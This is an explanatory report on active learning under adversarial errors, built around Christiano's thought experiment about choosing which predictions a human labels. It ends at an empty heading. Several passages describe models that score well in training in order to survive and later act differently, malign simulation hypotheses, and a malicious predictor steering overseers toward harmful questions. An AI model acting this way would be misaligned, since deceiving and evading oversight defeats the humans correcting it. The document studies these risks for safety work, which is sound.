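# Active Learning When a Model's Errors Are Adversarial: How Uncertainty and Disagreement Heuristics Can Fail

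## How a learner chooses which examples to have labelled

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learning program chooses which examples a human will label. A label is the correct answer for an example, such as "spam" for an email, "verb" for a word in a sentence, or a full reply for a question. In passive learning, the ordinary alternative, the program learns from labelled examples drawn at random. Choosing helps because unlabelled examples are usually plentiful, but labelling them takes time and skill. Marking the individual sounds in one minute of recorded speech can take nearly seven hours, according to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010).

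Most methods request labels for examples on which a model is unsure or several models disagree. This works when the model is unsure about the examples it gets wrong, but it may not work when the model is confidently wrong. In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, an essay on the website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the extreme case, asking whether a learner can still find the examples that matter if its errors fall wherever they do the most harm.

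### A threshold on a line

Suppose inputs are drawn uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is 1 above some unknown threshold and 0 below it. A learner whose estimate of the threshold is off by ε mislabels a fraction ε of inputs. The target is an error rate of one in a million.

Labelling numbers chosen at random locates the threshold slowly. A new label adds information only if its number falls between the highest number so far labelled 0 and the lowest so far labelled 1. That gap narrows as labels accumulate, so fewer and fewer random numbers land in it. After 100,000 random numbers have been labelled, there is still an 82 percent chance that none of them lies within a millionth of the threshold. Zhang states the general result in *Active Learning with Connections to Confidence-rated Prediction*. The number of randomly chosen examples that must be labelled grows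 at least in proportion to 1/ε, which here means on the order of a million.

A learner that picks its own inputs can find the threshold by binary search. It first queries 0.5, which means asking a human for the correct label of that example. If the label is 1, the threshold lies below 0.5 and the learner queries 0.25 next; if the label is 0, it queries 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that can still contain the threshold, so k queries leave an interval of length 1/2^k, and about log2(1/ε) queries are enough to reach an accuracy of ε. An accuracy of one in a million takes 20 queries, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million, and one in a billion takes ten more. With randomly chosen examples, the same improvement requires a thousand times as many labels.

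The theory has names for the parts of this example. A hypothesis is one candidate rule for mapping inputs to labels, here one possible position of the threshold, and the learner starts with a whole class H of them. The version space V contains the hypotheses that fit every label seen so far:

V = {h in H : h(x) = y for every labelled example (x, y)}

The disagreement region contains the inputs on which at least two of those survivors give different answers:

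DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h, h′ in V}

After a label of 1 at 0.5 and a label of 0 at 0.25, the version space is the set of rules with thresholds between 0.25 and 0.5, and the disagreement region is the set of inputs between the same two numbers. The two sets are easy to confuse here because they span the same interval, but in richer classes of rules their sizes are only loosely related. For example, if a version space contains just two rules and they contradict each other on every input, the disagreement region is the entire input space.

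*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the idea with an old parable about a neural network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the training photographs, all the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. The rule "bright means Soviet" therefore fitted the labels as well as the intended rule did, and both were in the version space. One labelled picture of an American tank on a sunny day would have eliminated the brightness rule.

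Label complexity is the number of queries a method needs to reach a stated accuracy. The usual formal definition requires the method to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error is at most ε above that of the best hypothesis in the class. For thresholds, binary search has a label complexity that grows with log(1/ε).

All of this assumed that some threshold labels every input correctly, which theorists call the realizable case. In the agnostic case, the hypothesis class may contain no perfect hypothesis, either because the labels are noisy or because the class cannot express the true rule. Suppose the correct label is 1 above 0.6 and also between 0.10 and 0.11. The best threshold is still 0.6, which mislabels 1 percent of inputs, and binary search closes in on it without ever querying that small interval. With noisy labels, the search can miss the true threshold. If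 the human mistakenly answers 1 at 0.5, the search discards the half of the line that contains the threshold and never returns to it. Zhang judges that search methods of this type mostly work only in the realizable case, and that their extensions to noisy labels are brittle.

### Where the queries come from

The binary search described above queries exact points, such as 0.25. A query on an input that the learner makes up is called a membership query. This causes no trouble for numbers on a line, but Settles reports that when Lang and Baum tried it in 1992 with handwritten characters and human labellers, many of the generated images were unrecognizable hybrids that nobody could label. Invented queries work better when the labels come from experiments. Settles also describes a laboratory robot that designed and ran its own tests on yeast mutants, at about a hundredth of the cost of randomly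 generated experiments.

The more common arrangement gives the learner a pool, a large collection of real but unlabelled examples, and lets it query any of them in any order. The threshold learner can work this way too. It draws on the order of 1/ε unlabelled numbers, queries the smallest and the largest, and then repeatedly queries the median of those whose labels it cannot yet infer. With a pool of about a million numbers, it needs only about 20 labels to infer the rest.

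In a stream, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide whether to query each one as it arrives. In the strict version, it cannot go back to an example it skipped. This suits devices with little memory and simplifies proofs. With both pools and streams, the queries are sensible because every example comes from the real source. However, the learner cannot query an example that never turned up, which matters when errors are rare.

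### Four rules for choosing

**Uncertainty sampling** uses a single model that assigns a probability to each possible label. The name comes from *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994). The program in that paper trains a classifier on a few labelled texts and applies it to every unlabelled text. It then asks a person to label the few texts whose probability of belonging to the category is closest to 0.5, retrains on everything labelled so far, and repeats. On newswire headlines, this method matched the performance of random sampling with as little as one five-hundredth of the labels.

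With three or more labels, "closest to 0.5" no longer specifies a single quantity. Settles lists three replacements. Here, P(y | x) is the probability the model gives to label y on input x, and y1 and y2 are the labels it rates most and second most probable.

- Least confidence: query the x with the largest 1 − P(y1 | x).
- Margin: query the x with the smallest P(y1 | x) − P(y2 | x).
- Entropy: query the x with the largest −Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x), where the sum runs over all labels.

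Margin, least confidence and entropy can select different inputs. For example, a model might give the three labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 on one input and 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 on another. Margin selects the first input, because its top two probabilities differ by 0.01 rather than 0.10. Least confidence selects the second (0.60 against 0.50), and so does entropy (1.57 bits against 1.07). With only two labels, all three formulas reduce to Lewis and Gale's original.

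On the threshold problem, a model whose probability rises smoothly from 0 to 1 is least certain at its current estimate of the threshold, so uncertainty sampling queries that point. If the estimate is in the middle of the version space, this is binary search. The uncertainty formulas don't guarantee this position, because they use only one model's probabilities and don't account for the other hypotheses that fit the same labels. Lewis and Gale recognised this problem and listed underestimation of the true uncertainty among the theoretical failings of a single classifier.

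**Query by committee** brings in some of those other hypotheses. In 1992 Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee*, proposed drawing an even number of hypotheses at random from the version space and querying an input on which half of them answer one way and half the other. They justified the rule by counting information. If a query splits the version space into fractions p and 1 − p, the answer yields on average

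−p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) bits.

A label yields one bit of information on average, the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry, when the committee of hypotheses splits evenly on the input, but only 0.08 bits when the split is 99 to 1. One of the two test problems in "Query by Committee" is finding a threshold on a line, which the paper calls the high-low game. In that game, a very large committee chooses the same queries as binary search. If inputs are chosen at random instead, the average information per label falls toward zero, because all the remaining hypotheses soon agree on most inputs.

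For more than two labels the usual score is vote entropy. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, scale it to run from 0 to 1. With k committee members, C possible labels, and V(y, x) members voting for label y on input x, the score is

D(x) = −(1 / log min(k, C)) Σ (V(y, x)/k) log(V(y, x)/k).

The disagreement score is 0 when the committee is unanimous and 1 when its votes are spread as evenly as possible. In the simplest version, the learner draws a new two-member committee for each example and asks for the example's label if the two members disagree.

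They show how this departs from one model's doubt with a machine that flips coloured coins, where the learner has to predict heads or tails from the colour. Four models, all plausible given the flips so far, estimate each colour's chance of heads:

| Colour | Chance of heads in the four models | Average entropy of the single models | Vote entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
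| Blue | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Any single model's predictions are almost equally uncertain for red and blue coins. But all four models predict heads for red, so another red flip is unlikely to change that prediction, even if it is often wrong. The uncertainty about red comes from the randomness of the flip itself. On blue, the models are split two against two, so more flips would help resolve the disagreement. Uncertainty sampling can waste labels on red coins. A committee avoids this, but it can only reveal disagreements among the models it contains.

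**Disagreement-based selection** uses the whole version space instead of a sample from it. In Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (1994), the learner queries an example if it lies in the disagreement region and skips it otherwise. Skipping is safe in the realizable case because the version space contains the correct hypothesis, so wherever all its hypotheses agree, they are right. For the same reason, the error of any hypothesis in the version space cannot exceed the probability that a random input falls in the disagreement region.

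Cohn and colleagues arrived at this method partly by watching the single-model approach fail. They trained a neural network on a target with two separate regions, using an initial random sample that had missed the region on the right. The network drew a sharp boundary around the left-hand region and was uncertain only along that boundary. After ten rounds of querying, it had still not requested any labels from the right-hand region. The true disagreement region would have included that area, because other weight settings for the same network fitted the labels but gave different predictions there.

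The rule queries an example on which a single surviving hypothesis disagrees with the rest as readily as one that splits them in half. On the threshold problem, this adds few queries. A random point inside the remaining interval yields 0.72 bits on average, by Seung and colleagues' formula, so one-in-a-million accuracy takes about 28 queries, compared with 20 for binary search. The main difficulty is computing the region where the surviving hypotheses disagree, which Cohn and colleagues had to approximate for anything as complicated as a neural network. An approximation that is too large wastes some labels, while one that is too small can leave out inputs on which the model is wrong.

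To eliminate as much as possible with each answer, a learner can query **maximum-contention points**, the inputs on which the weight of its surviving hypotheses is most evenly split among the possible answers. Each hypothesis's weight might be its probability given the labels so far. If W(y, x) is the total weight of the surviving hypotheses that answer y on input x, the learner queries the x that minimizes the largest W(y, x). Christiano's essay relies on points like these for the case where a predictor's hypotheses can be inspected. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* discusses a simplified version with n predictors, one good and the rest arbitrarily bad, in which the learner looks for questions on which they disagree and puts those to the human.

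The rule is a close relative of generalized binary search, which extends halving from the line to any class of hypotheses. In Zhang's formulation, the learner first groups together hypotheses that agree on every example in the pool, and then queries the example x that minimizes

max(number of surviving groups that answer 1 on x, number that answer 0 on x).

A learner can look for questions that divide the hypotheses evenly by number or by total weight. Suppose four hypotheses have weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. A question that separates the first two from the last two divides them evenly by number, but puts 0.8 of the weight on one side. A question that separates the first from the other three divides the weight evenly. If the weights are accurate probabilities, dividing by weight gives more information per answer on average.

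On the line, an almost even split is always available. In other classes, even the best question may separate only one hypothesis from the rest, and then no way of choosing questions can keep the number of labels logarithmic. Using the rule also requires a list of the surviving hypotheses and a weight for each. Seung and colleagues noted that for most interesting models nobody can compute how an input divides the version space, so they used a committee instead. Even drawing a committee is a problem with an opaque predictor, a model whose predictions can be read but whose underlying hypotheses cannot.

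### What "adversarial" can refer to

Writers on machine learning use the word for at least four things, and results about one do not automatically apply to the others.

In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano (2016) observes that theorists can often prove a learner will not make too many mistakes in total, but can say very little about when it will make them. Treating the model's errors as adversarial means assuming that, within the bound on their total, they happen wherever they do the most harm, whether or not anyone intends it. The assumption is mainly a stress test, and Christiano takes failure under it as a sign that the training data may have left something out, though he also describes some admittedly outlandish ways in which a model's errors could be strategic.

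Corrupted labels are wrong answers from human labellers, caused by carelessness or tampering, like the false answer at 0.5 that ruined the binary search. In an adversarial order of inputs, an opponent picks which example comes next, so the learner can no longer count on random draws from a fixed source. An attacker who supplies data changes the examples themselves. Taylor and colleagues mention spammers, who reword their messages in response to the filter and so break the assumption that future email will resemble the training set.

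From here on, this report is about the model's own errors. It discusses corrupted labels, hostile orderings and attackers only where the theory about them applies to those errors. The theory of hostile orderings applies quite directly, because a guarantee that holds for every order of questions also holds for the worst one.

### Log loss and regret

A bound on total error needs a unit, and for a model that answers with probabilities, the usual one is log loss. If the model gave probability p to the correct answer, its loss is −log2 p bits. Confident mistakes therefore incur large losses, since the loss is 1 bit when p is 1/2, 2 bits when p is 1/4, and 10 bits when p is 1/1024.

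Regret is a model's total log loss minus the total log loss of a benchmark on the same questions. In Christiano's problem, the benchmark is a reference predictor whose answers are acceptably good. Suppose the reference predictor gives the correct answer probability 1/2 on each of three questions, for a total loss of 3 bits. A model that gives the correct answers probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/16 loses 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 bits, so its regret is 3 bits. A model that gives each correct answer probability 1/4 also loses 6 bits and has the same regret. Regret alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is slightly worse on every question or matches the benchmark on two and fails badly on the third.

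Regret also grows only on questions for which the learner receives the correct answer. Christiano calculates that if humans check a random 1 percent of a system's decisions, each counted mistake corresponds on average to 100 bad decisions, 99 of them unchecked. A guarantee of at most ten counted mistakes therefore permits about a thousand bad decisions. In this setting, a rule for choosing queries is useful to the extent that it lowers that multiplier.

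## Christiano's thought experiment about adversarial errors

In an Arbital essay, Christiano imagines a system that answers questions by predicting what a human would say. Every day it receives N = 100,000 questions, and the human has time to answer only one. A day is bad if even one of the 100,000 predictions is unacceptable. Christiano asks how the system can use its own predictor to choose which question the human answers, to minimize the total number of bad days.

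The essay grants two facts about the predictor, both relative to the reference predictor:

- If the predictor's expected log loss over a day's questions is less than 1 bit above the reference predictor's, all its answers that day are acceptable.
- Over any sequence of labelled questions, the predictor's total log loss is at most R = 10 bits above the reference predictor's.

The questions come from the same distribution every day, so a solution does not have to handle a changing world. It may pick questions from the day's list, invent new ones, change how the system makes its predictions, or ask for predictions out of order, such as today's answer given tomorrow's. It may assume that the reference predictor can predict which questions the trained predictor will answer badly, but not that the reference predictor predicts the human perfectly. It must work even when the trained predictor's errors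 are adversarial.

### A million bad days

The simplest strategy is to label a random question each day. On a bad day, the predictor's expected excess loss, summed over all N questions, is at least 1 bit, because otherwise the first fact would make the day good. A randomly chosen question therefore carries at least 1/N bits of excess loss on average. After B bad days, the labelled questions from those days have accumulated at least B/N bits on average, and the second fact caps the total at R. So

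B/N ≤ R, which gives B ≤ N·R = 1,000,000.

For example, the predictor might have an excess loss of 1 bit on a single question and none elsewhere. A random choice finds that question about once in 100,000 days, so the predictor's allowance of ten such discoveries would last about a million days, or more than 2,700 years.

This derivation makes an unstated assumption about the other days. The 10-bit cap applies to the net total, so a predictor that does better than the reference predictor on good days can have more bad days without exceeding the cap. The figure of a million holds if the predictor gains no such advantage on average. That would follow if the reference predictor gave the true probabilities of the human's answers, since no predictor can have a lower expected log loss. But Christiano rules out assuming perfect prediction, so the bound needs a weaker condition.

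The system must also be unable to predict which questions will be randomly chosen for labelling. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano has the overseer decide which questions to label only after the system has answered them. The labelled questions then cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that does well on them must also do well on the others.

### A thousand bad days

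Christiano does not think any strategy can guarantee fewer than about min(2^R, N) bad days, or roughly 1,000 here. He bases this on a case with many equally likely models, each of which makes one prediction that the others do not.

Suppose the same 100,000 questions come up every day, and the predictor is an equal mixture of 1,024 "single-exception models". Each model has one question of its own that it answers differently from all the others, and the models agree on all remaining questions. One of them matches the human on every question and serves as the reference predictor.

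Suppose the correct model's own question is number 700. The predictor gives the right answer to it a probability of 1/1024, so it loses 10 bits and the day is bad. A label on question 700 would identify the correct model, but the learner can't distinguish that question from the 1,023 others, because on each one a single model disagrees with all the rest. Labeling any of the others eliminates only the model that disagrees there. The learner can therefore do no better than eliminate one model a day, which takes about 512 days on average and 1,023 in the worst case. Inventing new questions doesn't help, because the models agree on all of them.

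The mixture uses exactly the 10 bits that the problem allows. Suppose the first j labels each eliminate one wrong model. Together they use log2(1024/(1024 − j)) bits. If the next label falls on question 700, the mixture gives the right answer probability 1/(1024 − j), which uses another log2(1024 − j) bits. The two amounts add up to log2(1024) = 10 for any j.

With 2^R models instead of 1,024, the same argument gives about 2^R bad days. The number of bad days is limited to N because each model needs its own question, and because a learner that labels one question a day finishes the whole list after N days. With 100,000 questions, 2^R exceeds this limit once R reaches 17.

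If the learner can see the models and their weights, it can guarantee the lower figure. Suppose models at least as good as the reference predictor hold at least 1/1000 of the weight, and every model gives definite answers. Whenever the weighted majority gets a question wrong, the good models are in the minority, so the maximum-contention point has at least 1/1000 of the original weight on each side. The human's answer eliminates one side, which can happen at most 1,000 times.

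With an opaque predictor, the learner sees only the blended probabilities. Christiano knows of no clear way to use these to find the gap between the predictor's loss and the reference predictor's, which is the quantity that matters. He would be very happy with a bound of 2^R for this case, or with any bound that does not grow with N.

### How generous is R = 10?

The lower figure is small only because R is small. Ten bits of regret means that the correct model starts with about a thousandth of the total weight. Christiano returned to the same construction in a comment on Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), which proposes an imitator that asks a human for help when plausible models disagree. He concluded that the number of queries must grow in proportion to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of the correct model. For a model of a human, he put p at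 probably less than 2^(−10^14). An R near 10 therefore assumes that ordinary training has already supplied nearly all the information needed to identify the correct model.

Cohen accepted the conclusion about the construction but called the situation "pretty preposterous" in the real world. Most wrong models fail on ordinary observations, so each observation eliminates a large share of them, and the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. The models that survive this phase can predict correctly but deviate on rare occasions. From then on, the outcome depends on the ratio of their weight to the correct model's. Cohen expected this ratio to be favourable, because a model that deviates has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it, which should take a longer program.

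Christiano replied that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a longer one and then run it. If models are a trillion bits long, he would not be surprised if the intended model took 100 more bits to specify than a treacherous one. That difference would require a number of queries proportional to 2^100, which is infeasible, so the thousand-day figure depends on the size of the difference, which nobody has measured.

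In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano describes a setting where many bad decisions are tolerable because no single one is ruinous. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do, k the delay before new data can correct the system, and T the number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved system, to at most order ρk√T. This bound grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per decision would shrink toward zero as T increases. But if one decision can do irreparable harm, ρ is so large that the bound is useless.

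### Why assume the worst?

A limit on total errors doesn't restrict when they happen. Christiano's Arbital post on adversarial errors considers three responses. Researchers could give up on supervised learning, which is training on labelled examples. They could come to understand it well enough to control when the errors happen. Or they could build systems that withstand a few errors at the worst possible moments, which is the least demanding of the three. Christiano thinks the first would sacrifice too much, because supervised learning works so well. He doubts the second, partly because the statements researchers would want to prove may not be true.

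Assuming that errors are adversarial also helps to test a scheme. If a scheme works when errors are scattered but breaks when they fall on particular questions, its safety depends on an unstated assumption about where errors fall. Often these will be questions on which the system almost never receives feedback. Christiano grants that some algorithms may fail this test and still work in practice. He advises finding an assumption that excludes the specific failure, or else distrusting the scheme. A proof that covers adversarial errors also covers any similar gaps that nobody has noticed.

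Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, compares this kind of reasoning to cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they don't believe this is usually true, because a method that works under that assumption will also work in every easier case. Shlegeris distinguishes this assumption from the claim that something is actually working against the designer, which needs separate evidence.

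The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, still works on a similar principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* includes the rule never to conclude that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. The essay's reason is that training has heavily optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas natural data has not been optimized this way. ARC therefore tries to estimate the rate of rare failures from the model's internal workings.

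### Errors that could really be strategic

Christiano describes two ways in which errors might come at the worst time. The first arises from selection. Training tries out many models and keeps those that score well. A model can score well because it does the task, or because it has aims of its own and recognises that it needs a good score to survive. Christiano compares the second case to humans whom aliens have bred to solve challenges. If the humans found out, some might deliberately fail a challenge to escape. Such a model would do well throughout training and then behave differently once its survival no longer depended on its score.

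The second arises in a Bayesian predictor, which weights hypotheses by how plausible they were at the start and how well they have predicted since. Some wrong hypotheses almost always make the same predictions as the correct one, so they keep their weight indefinitely because almost no evidence counts against them. Christiano's example is the hypothesis that the world is a computer simulation. It predicts ordinary physics until the simulators stop the program or change the rules, and a predictor that gives it weight may answer strangely whenever such a change seems likely.

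In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) explains why the timing might be deliberate. The argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs compute whole universes, which may contain intelligent beings. If these beings simulate our world and want to influence it, they have a reason to alter the simulation when someone here relies on the prediction.

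Christiano writes that he doesn't know whether anything this outlandish could actually happen. Shlegeris raises a more specific doubt, noting that the training process is not itself an adversary. If half the models that training might find are harmless, training has an even chance of finding a harmless one, so the risk depends on how common the strategic models are. This is a reason not to assume the worst about which model training finds, but a strategic model would still be dangerous once in use.

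In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a more technical objection to the simulation argument. No program can compute Solomonoff induction, so beings inside a program cannot work out how to steer it. They could reason about a practical, computable predictor, but such a predictor would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe to make one prediction is very slow. A commenter replied that the beings don't need exact knowledge, just as one of ten experts advising a government can try to manipulate it without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts.

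Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, moved partway toward accepting the argument. Solomonoff induction does not account for the predictor running on a machine inside the world it predicts, which might give the simulation hypothesis an undeserved advantage. But the hypothesis still requires a simple universe where intelligent life evolves fairly early, has spare computing power and cares about influencing other universes. Wyeth guessed that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

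These doubts weaken the claim that a simulation would steer a real predictor, but they don't affect the use of adversarial errors as a stress test. If strategic errors do occur, Christiano's remedy is the same as for ordinary ones. Each time a human catches an error, the responsible model or hypothesis loses some of its weight, so it can only do harm a limited number of times. The remedy depends on humans labeling the inputs where errors occur, which hardly ever happens in his main example.

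### Counting primes by halves

Christiano aims the example at a scheme he proposed in *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*. In this scheme, a human judges a system's answer with the help of the same system's answers to simpler questions. The scheme then picks one of the simpler questions at random, and the human judges its answer in the same way. This process repeats with simpler and simpler questions.

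Suppose the overseer asks the learner whether the number of primes between 1 and 8000 is even or odd. The overseer then asks the same question about 1 to 4000 and about 4001 to 8000, and rewards the first answer if it is consistent with the other two. One of the halves, chosen at random, goes through the same check. After about 13 halvings, a single number is left, and the overseer checks by hand whether it is prime. If the learner would pass every check, whichever halves were chosen, all its answers must be correct.

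Now suppose the learner has one false belief, that 1 is a prime number. Its answers for the largest ranges are as follows.

| Range | Number of primes | Correct answer | Learner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8000 | 1,007 | odd | even |
| 1 to 4000 | 550 | even | odd |
| 4001 to 8000 | 457 | odd | odd |
| 1 to 2000 | 303 | odd | even |
| 2001 to 4000 | 247 | odd | odd |

The answer to the main question is wrong, but it passes the check because two odd numbers add up to an even one. The next check down the left side also passes, since an even and an odd number add up to an odd one. The checks continue to pass at every level until the range has shrunk to the number 1. If the learner had answered the main question correctly and left the other answers unchanged, it would have failed the check.

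The random path ends at the number 1 about once in 8,000 runs. In the other 7,999, the learner receives no sign of its error and the final answer is wrong again. Christiano calculates that even a learner split evenly on whether 1 is prime would make 8,000 errors on average before finding out, although by the usual count of mistakes it should need only one. The errors multiply as in N·R, with 8,000 possible endpoints in place of the 100,000 daily questions, and a common misconception about the number 1 is enough to cause this.

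Christiano concluded that such a scheme needs a way to direct labels to the points most likely to be surprising. His follow-up, *Handling errors with arguments*, replaces the random checks with challenges from a second AI system, and he describes this as a form of active learning.

### The tree-structured version

The Arbital essay ends with a harder version of the problem, in which the questions form a tree like the one for the primes. Each day has a separate question for every string of at most k = 100 bits. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 such strings, so the system will never ask most of the questions. A day can still be bad just because the predictor would answer one of them badly if asked.

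In Christiano's example, a user wants to know how many prime numbers are exactly 100 bits long. Each string of bits s stands for the question of how many of those primes begin with s. The human can answer it by asking the system about s followed by 0 and s followed by 1, then adding the two results. If the predictor gives an absurdly large number for primes that begin with 100100, the human's total for 10010 will also be far too large.

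The error can spread even if nobody asks about 100100. At 10010, the predictor must predict what the human would answer after consulting the system. If it correctly predicts the absurd number one level down, its prediction for 10010 will include that number, and so will its predictions for 1001, for 100 and eventually for the whole question. These predictions are all bad answers, even though they accurately forecast what the human would say.

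Random labelling is impractical at this scale, since with 2.5 × 10^30 questions, N·R is about 2.5 × 10^31 days. A random walk down the tree, as in the prime-counting scheme, has a 1 in 2^100 chance of reaching any particular 100-bit string. The construction with single-exception models still gives a lower limit of only about 1,000 bad days, because 2^R does not depend on N. The ratio of N·R to this lower limit grows from about a thousand in the original problem to more than 10^28.

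Christiano expects this version to be harder to state precisely and much harder to solve. He writes that if it turns out to be impossible, that would be a real challenge to his bootstrapping plan, in which a system handles hard questions by answering many easier ones.

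## Constructed cases in which each query strategy misses the error

Active learning has several standard ways to judge which label would help most. Christiano writes in the Arbital essay that none of them seems to work in the worst case, but he does not discuss them individually. One numerical example is enough to test them all.

Suppose the same 100,000 yes-or-no questions come up every day.

- On 1,000 of them, the exception questions, 1,000 equally weighted single-exception models disagree. Model 1 answers yes to question 1 and no to the other 999, model 2 answers yes only to question 2, and so on. Model 700 is right, so the human says yes to question 700 and no to the rest.
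- The other 99,000 questions are noisy. Each time one comes up, the human says yes with a probability of 1 percent and no otherwise. Every model gives exactly these probabilities.

The predictor reports the average of the 1,000 models. On question 700 it assigns yes a probability of 1/1000, so it answers no and the day is bad. The right model has 1/1000 of the weight, which corresponds to log2(1000) = 9.97 bits of regret, just under the 10 bits that Christiano allows.

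### Uncertainty sampling queries the noise

The entropy of the prediction on question 700 is

−0.001 log2 0.001 − 0.999 log2 0.999 ≈ 0.011 bits,

and on a noisy question it is

−0.01 log2 0.01 − 0.99 log2 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits.

Uncertainty sampling therefore queries a noisy question. All 1,000 models gave the human's answer the same probability, so their weights stay equal and the predictor's output does not change. The rule picks a noisy question again the next day and never reaches question 700. Even random labelling would reach it after 100,000 days on average.

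With only two possible answers, margin and least confidence select the same question. Noise need only exceed 0.1 percent, rather than reach 1 percent, to put the noisy questions ahead of the exception questions. Without noisy questions, the rule would do well, since the exception questions would tie for first and each label would either eliminate a wrong model or identify the right one.

Uncertainty sampling also works when the right answer has a larger share of the weight. Christiano's short forum post *active learning for opaque predictors* describes a predictor that puts 50 percent of its weight on the intended model of the world and 50 percent on a hostile simulation, which differs from the intended model in a few well-chosen situations. If the two hypotheses give opposite answers in one of those situations, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, far above 0.081, and one label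 eliminates the simulation. Uncertainty sampling fails on question 700 because 999 models give the same wrong answer there.

Label noise does much less damage on ordinary data. In *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, Uy (2026) compared margin-based uncertainty sampling with random sampling on three public datasets and found that margin sampling never did worse on average, even with 30 percent label noise.

The red coins exposed the same weakness. To correct it, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, propose a rule called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), which subtracts the randomness in the answers:

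score(x) = entropy of the averaged prediction on x − average entropy of the individual models' predictions on x.

On a noisy question the score is 0.081 − 0.081 = 0. On question 700 each model is certain of its answer, so the score is 0.011 − 0 = 0.011. BALD therefore ranks all 1,000 exception questions above all the noisy ones. But computing the second term requires the predictions of the individual models, or at least of a representative sample of them.

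### A committee is usually unanimous and wrong

Query by committee uses such a sample. A committee of ten models drawn at random from the 1,000 includes model 700 only 1 percent of the time. The other 99 percent of the time, the committee unanimously answers no to question 700. The committee would need 500 models to have an even chance of including model 700.

The committee still disagrees about other questions. Each of its ten members has an exception question to which it alone answers yes, so the vote entropy on each of these questions is 0.47. On the noisy questions, all ten members vote no and the vote entropy is 0. The learner therefore queries one of the ten exception questions and, in most cases, eliminates the member that answered yes to it. How much this helps depends on where the next committee comes from.

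If the learner draws ten new models each day from those not yet eliminated, it eliminates one wrong model a day and reaches question 700 after about 500 days on average. If it keeps the original committee of ten, it eliminates nine of them with nine labels. The remaining model is still wrong about question 700, but there is no longer any disagreement to prompt another query.

Neural-network committees fall between these extremes. Researchers usually train several networks from different random starting points, which does not sample fairly from all the hypotheses that fit the labels. *Large deviations for the perceptron model and consequences for active learning* (2019) uses this shortcut because fair sampling of a large committee quickly becomes computationally infeasible, and it checks that the committee is reasonably spread out. That check would not be enough here, since ten models can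 be well spread out among the 1,000 without including number 700.

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which all the networks in an ensemble fail in the same systematic way, so the differences among their predictions don't reveal the failure. Disagreement is still a better guide than total uncertainty when the ensemble is varied enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that active learning on images benefited most from a score based on disagreement over the most likely label.

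### Visible hypotheses limit the damage

If the learner has access to every model's predictions, the disagreement region consists of the 1,000 exception questions, because all the models give the noisy questions the same probabilities. A learner that always queries a question in this region misses the error at most 999 times.

In the noiseless case, the proof covers any 1,000 models that give definite answers, if one of them matches the human on every question.

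1. The learner discards a model only when the human's answer contradicts it, so it never discards the right one.
2. If all the surviving models agree on every question in a day's list, they agree with the right model, and the day is good.
3. A bad day's list must therefore contain a question on which two survivors differ. The learner queries it, and the human's answer contradicts at least one of them.
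4. Each bad day thus removes at least one wrong model, and there are only 999.

Noisy questions on which all the models agree do not affect this argument, because the learner never queries them while any disagreement remains. But if the human gave the opposite of their usual answer to the exception questions 1 percent of the time, a single no to question 700 would make the learner discard the right model. The learner would have to reduce models' weights instead of discarding them. With models that allow for this noise, each contrary answer would divide a model's weight by 99 relative to models that predicted the answer.

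Querying the maximum-contention point gives no advantage among the exception questions, since each one separates a single model from the rest. It would help if the list also contained a question that split the models more evenly, such as one on which 500 models predict yes and 500 predict no. A learner using this strategy would query that question first and discard 500 models, leaving at most 499 more bad days. A learner that picked at random from the disagreement region would have a 1 in 1,001 chance of querying it first.

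Visible hypotheses also make the tree-structured problem easier. The discussion under *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* describes a recursive search from the main question. If two predictors disagree about the total number of 100-bit primes but agree that the human adds up two sub-answers, they must disagree about at least one of them. The learner moves to that sub-question and repeats the comparison. It finds the source of the disagreement within about 100 steps, although the tree has about 10^30 questions. The search works only if the disagreement changes the answer to the main question, so it would miss two errors that cancel out.

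A learner that searches for disagreement also gives bad models some control over what the human sees. The same post warns that a malicious predictor could deliberately disagree about a strange question that is harmful to ask. It therefore suggests asking only questions that come up naturally.

### What an opaque predictor conceals

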